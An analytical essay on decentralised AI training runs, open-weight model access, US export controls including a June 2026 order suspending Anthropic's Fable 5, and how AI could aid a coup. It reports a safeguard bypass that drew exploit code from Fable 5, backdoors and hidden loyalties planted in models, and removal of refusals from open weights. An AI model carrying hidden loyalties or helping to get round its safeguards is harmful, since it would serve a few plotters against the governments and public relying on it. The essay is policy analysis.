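Pluralis Research, the laboratory that wants to pay contributors in ownership, instead splits the model's layers between computers, so intermediate results must cross the internet for every piece of text. In the 2026 Pluralis run, one of these results was about 671 megabits, which would take more than three seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second connection. Avraham and colleagues designed the model so that these results could all be represented with about a hundredth as many numbers, which cut the transfer time to a few hundredths of a second.

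Toth and Oprisa go further in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026). They give each block of layers its own training goal, so a computer can train its block without waiting for results from the others. In their simulations of an unreliable network, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% of the updates arrived in time. The method would remove much of the communication between computers if it worked for large models, but they have tested it only on much smaller ones.

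### The training runs so far

The startup Prime Intellect produced the best-known early models trained across scattered computers. A group of approved participants trained INTELLECT-1 from scratch. INTELLECT-2 started from an existing model, QwQ-32B. Outside computers generated practice answers, which Prime Intellect scored and used to train the model further. Generating answers suits slow connections because a computer can do it for a long time before it needs an updated model.

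Nous Research also used approved participants to train its Consilience model, on a network called Psyche. Covenant AI's run in 2026 was the largest that anyone could join without approval. The scores in the table come from Lidin and colleagues, who gave the models the same multiple-choice exam, MMLU, on which guessing would score about 25%.

| Run | Weights | Training text | Contributors | Open to anyone? | Quality |
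|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 sites with 112 chips | No | 32.7% |
| INTELLECT-2, 2025 | 32 billion | Practice answers, starting from an existing model | More than 800 machines | Yes | Doubtful gain over the starting model |
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | Approved participants | No | 24.2% after its first run |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | At least 70 participants, up to 20 per round | Yes, with a suitable server | 67.1% |
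| Pluralis-8B, May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | 330 machines, about 60 at a time | Yes, with a suitable graphics card and a free place | Close to a comparable data-centre run |

The doubt about INTELLECT-2 comes from an outside test in which it seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, caution that the cause may be a general weakness of this kind of further training rather than the use of scattered computers.

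Covenant-72B is the best evidence that the approach works. On the same exam, Meta's Llama 2 of similar size scored 65.6%, although Meta had trained it on nearly twice as much text. But Llama 2 did better on several other tests. After K2, a 65-billion-weight model, and Covenant-72B had both been trained further for conversation, K2 scored 79.0% on school mathematics and Covenant-72B scored 63.9%. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so Covenant AI had matched a model about three years old.

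The training run was open to anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are data-centre hardware. Participants alternated between 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of exchanging changes to the model, so their chips were busy almost 95% of the time. A program called a validator applied their contributions to the model and tested whether its predictions improved. To catch people who copied someone else's work, it also compared the improvement on a participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text. A saboteur who planted a backdoor might still pass these checks, because a hidden behaviour needn't make the model's ordinary predictions worse.

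Pluralis-8B is a better test of what home computers can do. The run used mostly consumer graphics cards, and machines joined 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as much text as a data centre would have. The model's training error stayed close to that of a reference run in a data centre, but the reference run used the same compression and lasted less than half as long. The comparison therefore suggests that unreliable computers did little harm to training, but it does not measure the effect of the compression.

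### What contributors could refuse

Contributors to Pluralis-8B certainly never had its full weights, but Pluralis could almost certainly have assembled a complete copy. The company kept its own machines in all seven parts of the model and regularly saved the model's state to cloud storage. Avraham and colleagues nevertheless write that no single party ever had the full weights.

A contributor who objected to a military customer could have left, but others were waiting to join. Of the 612 computers or networks that asked, 404 never got in. When a large group left at once about two-thirds of the way through the run, the training error rose briefly and then recovered without anyone intervening. The engineers designed the system to survive departures, so a few people can't stop the work by leaving.

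Covenant AI's contributors can't refuse anyone the finished model, because the company published it under an Apache licence.

### The gap to the frontier

Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs of 2025 used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about 1,000 times less than xAI's Grok 4. The compute used to train frontier models had been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold gap equals about 4.3 years of growth (5^4.3 is roughly 1,000).

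Decentralised runs had been growing faster, about 20-fold a year since 2020. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, or mid-2031. It doesn't expect decentralised projects to catch up this decade, and even if they did, compression would cost them some quality.

The runs of 2026 give little sign that the rapid growth is continuing. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for every token, so Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations (6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion), which is within the range Epoch AI had already reported for 2025. Pluralis-8B used only 3.1 × 10^22. A project that had kept up with the trend would have used several times more than Covenant AI did, but two runs aren't enough to establish a slowdown, especially as Pluralis deliberately chose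 weak hardware.

Hardware is the main obstacle. Epoch AI thinks the communication methods could support much larger runs, and it uses earlier networks to estimate how big one might get. The volunteer project that simulated proteins during the pandemic could have done about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, roughly what GPT-4 took. Bitcoin's miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI chips would pay for a run of about 3 × 10^27 operations, above the frontier of late 2025. But if the frontier keeps growing fivefold a year, it will pass that level within a year or two. Few AI projects can also offer contributors the income that Bitcoin does.

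The startups have had much less to spend. Kryś and colleagues found that six of them had raised about $145 million in total by mid-2025, less than the cost of developing one leading model. Prime Intellect had hoped to match OpenAI's o3 by the end of that year. It trained its next, larger model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

For now, decentralised training offers an army or a criminal group almost nothing. Anyone who wants a model without depending on a supplier can download GLM-5.2 or a successor, and has no reason to spend weeks helping to train a weaker one. Kryś and colleagues think this would change if the companies that publish strong models stopped doing so. Volunteers could then keep improving the last published model, as Prime Intellect tried to do with QwQ-32B. This takes much less communication than training a model from scratch, so it is probably the more realistic way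 for a network to produce a model useful to an army.

### Why distributed and decentralised training need separate treatment

People often use "distributed" and "decentralised" as synonyms, partly because both rely on the same training methods. Kryś and colleagues want policymakers to distinguish them because different people are in control. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 at several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. One company ran each of these distributed runs, so a government would know whom to question and a court whom to order to stop. A decentralised run may have contributors in dozens of countries.

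Distributed and decentralised training have nearly opposite effects on the spread of capability. Distributed training helps the largest companies get around electricity shortages at any one site, so it probably strengthens their lead. Decentralised training could let more people take part in making powerful models, but it could also give those models to people whom no supplier would accept as customers.

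In principle, the owner of a distributed run can stop it fairly simply by switching it off. Kryś and colleagues fear that a fully decentralised run would have no such point of control, though they wrote in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralised.

That was still true of the main runs of 2026. In Pluralis's run, a single service called the Authorizer admitted every contributor and issued credentials that expired unless it renewed them. The first and last layers of the model ran only on Pluralis's own machines. Pluralis could have ended the run in minutes by turning them off, and a court could have ordered it to. Covenant AI's participants depended on the validator to choose whose work to use, and they exchanged their changes through storage provided by Cloudflare, a large American internet company.

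These central services made the runs practical by keeping out faulty and malicious computers, which is harder to do without a central authority. Future networks may manage without one, but for now someone is still in charge of a "permissionless" network, even though no person has to approve each contributor.

### Could large training runs become undetectable?

Many proposals for controlling AI assume that outsiders can notice a large training run because it needs a big building full of chips and a lot of electricity. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training continues to scale, this detectability "could erode within a decade". *Beyond Training* (2026) states this concern more strongly but cites Ansari for it, so it hardly counts as independent support.

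Ansari's warning is conditional, and much of the evidence for it comes from Kryś and colleagues, who said it was unclear whether low-communication methods could keep up with the frontier. Epoch AI's projection comes closest to testing this. If 2025 trends continued, decentralised runs would reach frontier scale in 2031, well within Ansari's decade. But they would have to grow 20-fold every year until then, and Epoch AI sees room for today's networks to become only 30 to 3,000 times larger. Even 3,000-fold growth would leave them behind a frontier that had kept growing.

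Open runs are also easy to find, because their organisers have to recruit strangers. Pluralis published a live dashboard showing the number and locations of the machines, and Covenant AI recorded its participants on a public blockchain. A government could learn about either run by visiting a website. Enforcement could be harder, because the government might struggle to identify every contributor or to stop people in other countries from taking part.

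A secret run is more likely to belong to one company or state using its own sites. Low-communication methods don't reduce the number of chips it needs, as Kryś and colleagues point out, and they may increase it. The sites would also remain large. In Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run uses about a dozen sites, averaging more than 800 megawatts each. Kryś and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2025 at well above 100 megawatts, so each of those sites would be bigger than most facilities that monitoring proposals were written for.

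Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. When Ansari wrote in April 2026, no published study had measured how often a power meter would mistake other work for AI training. Six months later, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reported a method that identified at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1% of the time. This is encouraging, but the result comes from simulated power data, and the method needs a meter on site, which a country that refuses inspections won't install.

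Ansari's claim therefore looks weak for frontier models and stronger for models some way behind. Developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability. If a model that could help someone build a biological weapon eventually takes only as much computing power as Covenant-72B did, about 160 chips could train it in months. Monitoring systems aimed at giant data centres would not detect that training, even if all the chips were in one room. The fall in required computing power is thus a larger threat to detection than scattering the computers, though scattering adds to the problem.

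### Who gains most from linking distant computers

Any method that helps volunteers train a model over slow connections also helps a company or government with several data centres. Unlike a volunteer network, a company or government owns its machines, so it doesn't need to check for cheating participants, and it can rent or build fast links between sites. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest cloud companies to adopt useful ideas from decentralised projects quickly and to stay ahead.

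*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) adapts the method so that one site can fail without halting the others, and it reports models about as good as those from standard training. A central service still combines the sites' work, which suits an organisation that wants to keep control. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), one test trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. That is at least 20 times the speed assumed in the 72-billion-weight example. Even so, Epoch AI expects the biggest developers to expand single sites to several gigawatts before they spread a training run across many.

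Armed forces with modest resources may have more to gain. A defence ministry with chips in five medium-sized data centres could combine them to train one model, without finding the land and electricity for a single large site. Epoch AI notes that the same techniques help developers reuse older hardware, which would help a state that can't buy the newest chips because of export rules. Such a state would still need a lot of chips, and for most purposes it could get a better model by fine-tuning a published one.

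Low-communication training also lets several data owners train a model together without handing over their data. Kryś and colleagues see this as a benefit for private records, such as car data and CCTV recordings, and for cooperation between countries. Two allied armies could train a model this way on drone footage that neither was willing to show the other. Each would have a copy of the weights, and neither could take back the other's copy if the alliance ended.

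## Does wider access reduce the concentration of power?

No decentralised network can yet train a model near the frontier, so almost everyone who wants a strong model gets it from a large company, either as a service or as downloadable weights. Supporters of open weights think that having the weights frees people from the company. Widder, Whittaker and West think the company still keeps most of its power through its chips, data and customers. Whether wider access reduces the concentration of power depends partly on whose power is meant.

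A company has power over its users if it can hurt them by refusing service, raising prices or changing how a model behaves. A state has power over other states if it can cut them off from models or chips they rely on. A small group has power over its own state if it can rule without needing anyone's cooperation. For companies and states, a rough measure of this power is how much people lose when they have to switch to the best alternative, which is little if several good alternatives are available.

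### Who supplies and runs open models

By mid-2026 Chinese models, most of them downloadable, handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to the model they choose. The National Law Review, which reports this figure, also says that Alibaba's Qwen models are the base for roughly 40% of new modified models on Hugging Face. OpenRouter's customers are developers who compare prices, so its figures probably overstate Chinese companies' share of the whole market. The figures also exclude people who use ChatGPT directly.

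Alibaba's 40% share gives it less power than it might seem to, because the company can't withdraw or reprice the copies of Qwen that people already have. Its influence comes more from its training choices, which carry over into the models that others build on Qwen.

In *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*, Amit Eyal Govrin, whose work includes designing AI systems for government data centres, gives examples of this influence. He writes that DeepSeek V3.2 described the 1989 events in Tiananmen Square as activities "aimed at maintaining social stability", while Moonshot AI's Kimi answered honestly. He also reports that one GLM model behaved differently on two hosting services, with a 15-point gap in test scores, because the hosts had put different filters around the same weights. He doesn't name the tests, so the figure is only a rough guide.

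The GLM example supports both sides. A host can change what users see without changing the weights, so it has some of a closed developer's power. But a user who dislikes one host's filters can use the same model through another host, while a user of a closed model has far fewer hosts to choose from.

### The chips needed to run Kimi K3

On 27 July 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Govrin calls it the largest open-weight model released by that date. Anyone may download it, but a computer has to hold the weights in fast memory to run it at a useful speed.

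At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes, or 1,400 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, and 1,400 divided by 141 is 9.93, so it takes at least ten chips merely to hold the model. Those ten would have 10 gigabytes left for the users' text and the model's intermediate results, which is too little for much real work. In practice an operator would need two eight-chip servers. Storing each parameter more precisely takes more memory:

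| Storage per parameter | Size of the weights | Fewest H200 chips | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1.4 TB | 10 | 2 |
| 8 bits | 2.8 TB | 20 | 3 |
| 16 bits | 5.6 TB | 40 | 5 |

Many people and organisations that are allowed to use a model can't run it. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, two servers cost about $420,000 a year (16 × $3 × 8,760 hours). A defence ministry or a bank could easily afford that, but a local newspaper couldn't. Running the model at home would take 59 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each.

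The newspaper can still pay one of several competing hosts for each request, which costs very little. Or a hundred newspapers could share two servers, at about $4,200 per newspaper, and set their own rules. This form of collective ownership is much easier than training a model together, although the members would have to take turns at busy times. A single newspaper could also run a smaller open model on its own machine, but that model would be perhaps a year behind the frontier.

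### The export order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few organisations that would use it to defend software. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

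The US government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

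The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to repair or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replies that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic was testing a claim made in its own defence, but *The New York Times* reported that some of the officials involved later thought the document that caused the alarm was misleading for much the same reason. If Anthropic is right, the order kept very little from attackers, who could have used Kimi K2.7 to find the same flaws.

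Access came back in stages. On 26 June, a second letter let "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked a larger number of harmless programming requests.

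According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the US government had worked with Anthropic to give Fable "alignment" with American interests. So foreign users regained access to a model whose behaviour the US government had helped to change. Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions in the second half of July.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

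American export rules cover controlled technology sent abroad and also "deemed exports", in which someone inside the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign national. If an engineer in Seattle gives a controlled design to a German colleague at the next desk, the law treats it as an export to Germany. The letter of 12 June was based on the assumption that a German who types a question into Fable has also received something the rules control.

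Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such access is probably not an export, because the user receives only an answer, not the weights or source code. In 2016 the Commerce Department said that "potential access" to a technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that the export rules don't cover. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, although the letter itself applied to every foreign national.

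The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory that can copy some of Fable's ability from its answers, a process called distillation, has in effect received some of the technology. The essay compares this with reverse-engineering ordinary software. A skilled programmer can, with much effort, reconstruct something like the source code from a finished program, yet the rules on deemed exports exempt finished programs.

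Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. The rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might count. That would be a reason to block dangerous answers. To block harmless requests as well, such as a Canadian asking Fable for a cake recipe, the government would have to argue that the filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. Rozenshtein also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export control, presumably because its members doubted that existing law covered it. The bill had not become law by November.

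A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it. The legal question matters for future orders, but the challenge did little to help foreign users in June because Anthropic had obeyed within hours. If a state can get a company to comply before disputing an order, it has most of the power it needs.

### Macron's response

Five days after the letter, G7 leaders met AI executives over lunch in Évian. French President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist". He asked the United States to share its best models with other democracies and promised more money for French AI in case it didn't, according to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). Bloomberg's *Macron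 Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) adds that he explored access through "trusted partners", though someone would still have to decide who qualified.

He also warned that American companies would lose value if their government could switch off foreign customers overnight. This limits a state's power to cut customers off, because each time the state uses it, customers have more reason to find another supplier. The threat is therefore probably most effective when the state doesn't carry it out.

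Many European politicians described the order as a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disagrees in *The Anthropic episode*. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everybody, and when the company refused, export law was the only tool they had. Export law applies to foreigners, which would explain the order's wording. American users also lost access.

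He is persuasive about the motive. A French hospital was using Fable to check its software, but still lost access because of a decision by a government its staff can't vote for. Christakis himself accepts that this dependence is real.

Money alone won't end the concentration of power soon. The European Union has 5–6% of the world's AI computing power, compared with about 75% in the United States, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that European businesses keep choosing American cloud services because they work better and are available sooner.

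### What users of downloaded models kept

The order did not affect people running downloaded models on their own machines. A ministry with GLM-5.2 on its server in June could keep using it, and the Commerce Department could not have prevented this by writing to a company.

That advantage was fairly small in practice. Fable's users could fall back on Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 or on GPT-5.5, so for 19 days they lost only the newest model's improvement over the second newest. The ministry with GLM-5.2 never had that improvement, since its model was about six months behind the frontier.

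Open weights would matter far more if Washington ordered every American developer to cut off a country at once. The country could then use open models about half a year behind the frontier, when it might otherwise have only what it could train itself. Many government offices would hardly notice the difference, since a six-month-old model can still translate letters, but a bank trying to find flaws in its software before attackers do would notice very quickly. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, describes this as a choice between "good enough" AI and the frontier, and suggests that many governments haven't yet worked out which of their tasks need which.

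A fallback could also make a cut-off less likely, because threatening a country achieves less if it can switch to another model within a week.

A country that downloads a model still needs chips to run it. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that officials fear these countries may pass the chips on. Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia have national models built on open weights, which they can keep indefinitely, but they may need US permission to buy the chips to run future models.

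### National models built on open weights

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has counted 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which are language models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) analyses the 40 language models whose makers disclose how they built them. Seventeen teams started from scratch, 19 started from an open-weight model and four did both. More than half of the 40 projects therefore depended on a model that someone else had published.

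The 23 projects that used such a file named 36 base models in total, since some used several. Meta's Llama accounted for 14, Mistral's models for seven, Google's Gemma for six, Alibaba's Qwen for five, OpenAI's speech model Whisper for three, and another supplier's model for one. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each supplier's share and adding the results. Here that gives about 0.24, about the same as a market with four equal suppliers. That is concentrated, but less dangerous than it would be if the suppliers could withdraw the models they have supplied.

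The balance is also shifting towards Qwen. Only one project, in Singapore, used Qwen before 2025, but one more adopted it in each quarter of that year: two in Thailand, one in Uganda, and K2 Think in the United Arab Emirates, a close American partner. A government that moves partly from Llama to Qwen gains a useful second source. The Centre for Future Generations warns that a government that moves entirely replaces one dependence with another.

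Countries that rely on open models need their suppliers to keep publishing new versions. Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed in 2026 because it was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form, according to the company, which plans to publish a successor. Chavez reports that Alibaba is also signalling a more closed approach, and China has drafted export controls of its own. If the main suppliers stopped publishing, the countries that relied on them would slowly fall behind. Governments that had trained a model from scratch, such as Switzerland with Apertus, would at least still have people who knew how to train another.

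### How AI could help a small group take over a state

Even if every country had good models and several suppliers, a president, a general or the head of an AI company might still use AI to seize power at home. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by Forethought. They focus mostly on AI that surpasses people at a broad range of tasks, so their argument rests on reasoning about future systems, with no actual AI-enabled coup to study. They describe three ways one could happen.

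#### Replacing people who could refuse

Anyone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed help from people who may refuse, such as soldiers to occupy the television station and officials to keep the ministries running. Davidson and colleagues argue that leaders could replace these people with AI systems that obey only the leaders themselves.

Suppose a plot needs ten commanders, each with a 30% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the plot has a 2.8% chance of succeeding (0.7^10). If obedient machines replace seven of them, the chance rises to 34% (0.7^3). Real commanders watch each other, so their refusals wouldn't be independent, but the plotters would still be better off with fewer people to persuade.

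Publishing weights does little to stop a president from using the army's AI to seize power, and it could make doing so easier. A developer can train its model to refuse an order to fire on parliament, but if the army has the weights, its engineers can remove that refusal, as people already do to make "abliterated" versions of open models. A closed supplier might keep refusing for longer, but a president in the middle of a coup would put far more pressure on it than the Pentagon put on Anthropic.

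Collective owners could refuse to license their model for such work, but the president could use a published one instead. A law that keeps people in command of armed units would address the danger more directly than changing who owns the model.

#### Hidden loyalties

The head of an AI project might secretly train a model to serve him. In one of the paper's examples, military robots pass every security test and carry out a coup once the army has deployed them. The government that bought the robots would not know that they took orders from someone else.

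Open weights probably help guard against hidden loyalties, because outside researchers can test a published model. An army can then confirm that it has received the file they tested by comparing digital fingerprints (short codes that change if anyone alters the file). The tests may still miss a hidden loyalty, as they may miss any other backdoor. The protection also ends when the army fine-tunes the model on secret data, because outsiders have never seen the altered file. An officer with access to the fine-tuning could plant a loyalty at that stage.

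Joint training would make it harder for one leader to control what goes into a model, as long as members inspect each other's work. It also gives more people a chance to tamper with the model. Tampering could be a worse problem in a model that a network holds in pieces than in an ordinary closed one, because outsiders might be unable to examine it or shut it down.

#### Exclusive access

A few officials or company executives might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning, persuasion or designing weapons. They could use it to gain power step by step, perhaps legally at first, until nobody could stop them.

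A mild version of exclusive access has already existed. For weeks after 26 June 2026, only organisations that the American government had approved could use Mythos 5. The National Law Review reported that OpenAI also accepted government approval rights over some of its customers. Officials had security reasons for these powers, and there is no sign that anyone wanted them for a coup. But such powers let a government decide which of its own country's institutions get the strongest tools.

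Open weights weaken this mechanism most directly. If courts, journalists and opposition parties can use a model nearly as good as the government's, they have a better chance of noticing a plot to seize power and defending their computers against it. A six-month lead over open models might matter little while models improve at today's pace, but it could be decisive if AI began to improve itself very quickly. Publishing old models wouldn't help if the plotters kept their best one secret.

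Computing power also limits what the opposition could do. If plotters controlled 100,000 chips and their opponents 1,000, and both sides ran each copy of Kimi K3 on sixteen chips, the plotters could run 6,250 copies and their opponents 62. The plotters could then get about a hundred times as much work out of the same model. Wider access would also give the model to other would-be plotters, such as a group of junior officers.

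Davidson and colleagues propose a middle course between secrecy and publication, in which AI projects share their strongest systems with several independent bodies and governments buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. A legislature's investigators could then use the same model as the executive without militias also getting access to it. The Pentagon's use of eight suppliers for classified networks partly matches this proposal, but all eight sell to the same department, and none of the agreements gives Congress a copy of the models.

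Collective ownership by states could reduce or increase the concentration of power. Forethought's 2026 plan would require six of nine founding countries to agree before anyone unlocked the weights, so a president who wanted sole use of the model would have to persuade five foreign governments. The proposal for MAGIC, a single laboratory for advanced AI, has no such rule to stop a small group from taking control of it.

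## Which legal controls still work once a model has no single holder?

Even when nobody controls every copy of a model, a government can still give orders to the suppliers that users depend on. People need chips to train and run the model, and many also need a company to rent them servers or adapt the model. No order will remove a published file from thousands of private computers, although a court can order a company to switch off a closed model.

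In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but thinks American export controls can still reduce the risks at certain chokepoints, where many users depend on a few suppliers. According to Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle*, his examples are the supply of computing power and services that help people customise models. He sees legal and practical obstacles to controlling the weights themselves and expects open-weight models to remain widely available whatever the United States does.

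### Chips and rented computing power

For several years Chinese companies could not legally buy the best American AI chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. Chip imports rose sharply in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out to stop these rentals with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

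A seller of advanced chips now needs a licence if it knows they are going to a foreign data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies from Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the threshold at 12 million units of "aggregate TPP" (total processing performance).

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips in a group. It takes 758 H100s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, to exceed an aggregate TPP of 12 million, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

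The seller can't protect itself by not asking questions. BIS expects it to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide these, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before the sale. A data centre that starts supplying that much computing power to a Chinese company after the chips arrive needs its own licence, even if somebody else imported them.

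The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country. It also exempts computing power used only for systems that recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale points out that the rule departs from BIS's older guidance on cloud computing, and that the remote access bill, which BIS supported, has not become law. A data centre challenging the rule in court could cite both facts.

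### How much a Chinese company could still rent

If a Chinese company rented 757 H100s, just under the limit, and ran them for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, it could do about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. That is roughly five times what Covenant-72B took, but about an eighth of what the largest Chinese training runs have used. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years, so the limit is a serious obstacle to training a frontier model.

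The limit is much less of an obstacle to running a model that somebody has already published. Kimi K3 fits on two servers with 16 H200 chips between them, and an H200 has the same TPP as an H100. The company could run 47 copies of the model without reaching the limit, which is plenty for an intelligence unit that wants to summarise intercepted messages. Other American rules restrict sales to foreign military users, but the data centre's operator would first have to discover that its customer was working for an army.

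### A network of many small contributors

BIS adds together the computing power of "linked data centres", so a Chinese company can't avoid the limit by splitting its work between several sites. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the links can be purely digital, as long as the sites share resources or balance workloads "as a unified whole". Computers that train one model over the internet fit this description fairly well. But BIS wrote the rule for commercial data centres, so applying it to volunteers' machines would take some interpretation.

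Most networks so far would be too small to exceed the limit anyway. Covenant-72B had up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200 chips. Twenty servers of eight B200s have an aggregate TPP of 5.76 million, less than half the limit, and it would take 42 such servers to exceed it. Pluralis-8B ran mostly on consumer graphics cards. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) gives a TPP of 4,800 as the main threshold for controlling a chip, and many gaming cards fall below it.

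The limit also applies only to computing power that the data centre supplies to or for a company from a listed country. A network that trains a model for the general public has no such customer, even if a Chinese military laboratory later downloads the model. If a Chinese company paid the network to train a model, the rule might apply.

BIS reads "for" broadly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the agency's explanation that the rule covers a customer from outside China who is training models for a Chinese company, taking part in such training, or "providing" models to it. Read literally, "providing" might cover a laboratory in France that rents foreign servers and publishes its weights, since Chinese companies could download them. BIS probably did not intend this, because the same rule abolished the American export control on weights. A cautious data centre operator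 might still ask the laboratory about its plans.

Even where the rule applied, a volunteer in Lisbon with one server would rarely know who else was in the network or how much computing power it had in total. A cloud company that rented servers to 50 contributors could find out more easily, and so could whoever coordinated the run. BIS could therefore have some control over a network built on rented servers, but very little over one built on home computers.

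### Orders to stop a training run

Both of the main decentralised training runs of 2026 had a company in charge that a court could have ordered to stop. If a future network had no such company, a government would have to pursue contributors one by one, in every country where they lived.

Governments also attach duties to training runs above a certain size. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, applies from 10^26 operations, and the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25. Training Covenant-72B took about 1/200 of the Californian threshold and 1/20 of the European one. Leaving volunteer projects alone makes sense while their models are weak, but as training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold could miss a small model that is good at something dangerous.

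### American controls on weights

In a 2024 report, the NTIA advised the US government not to restrict open weights for now, but to collect evidence on the risks, evaluate it regularly, and be ready to impose restrictions if the evidence justified them. This advice predates the open models that can turn Firefox fixes into working attacks, so officials following it today would have more reason for concern than in 2024.

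The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required companies to get a licence to export the weights of certain closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights, so a developer might have needed a licence to send weights to one customer in Brazil but not to publish them online. *The Open Weight Paradox* criticises this exemption because it left most open-source AI outside the controls.

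The exemption was consistent with American export rules, which generally don't cover information that anyone can already obtain. It would be hard to justify punishing a researcher for emailing a colleague a file that both could download.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and formally rescinded it in the November 2026 rule on remote access. Holland & Knight confirm that the rescission also removed the control on model weights. The United States now has no general export licence requirement for weights, whether open or closed. The government can still send an order to a particular company, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026, but such an order works only while the company controls access to the model.

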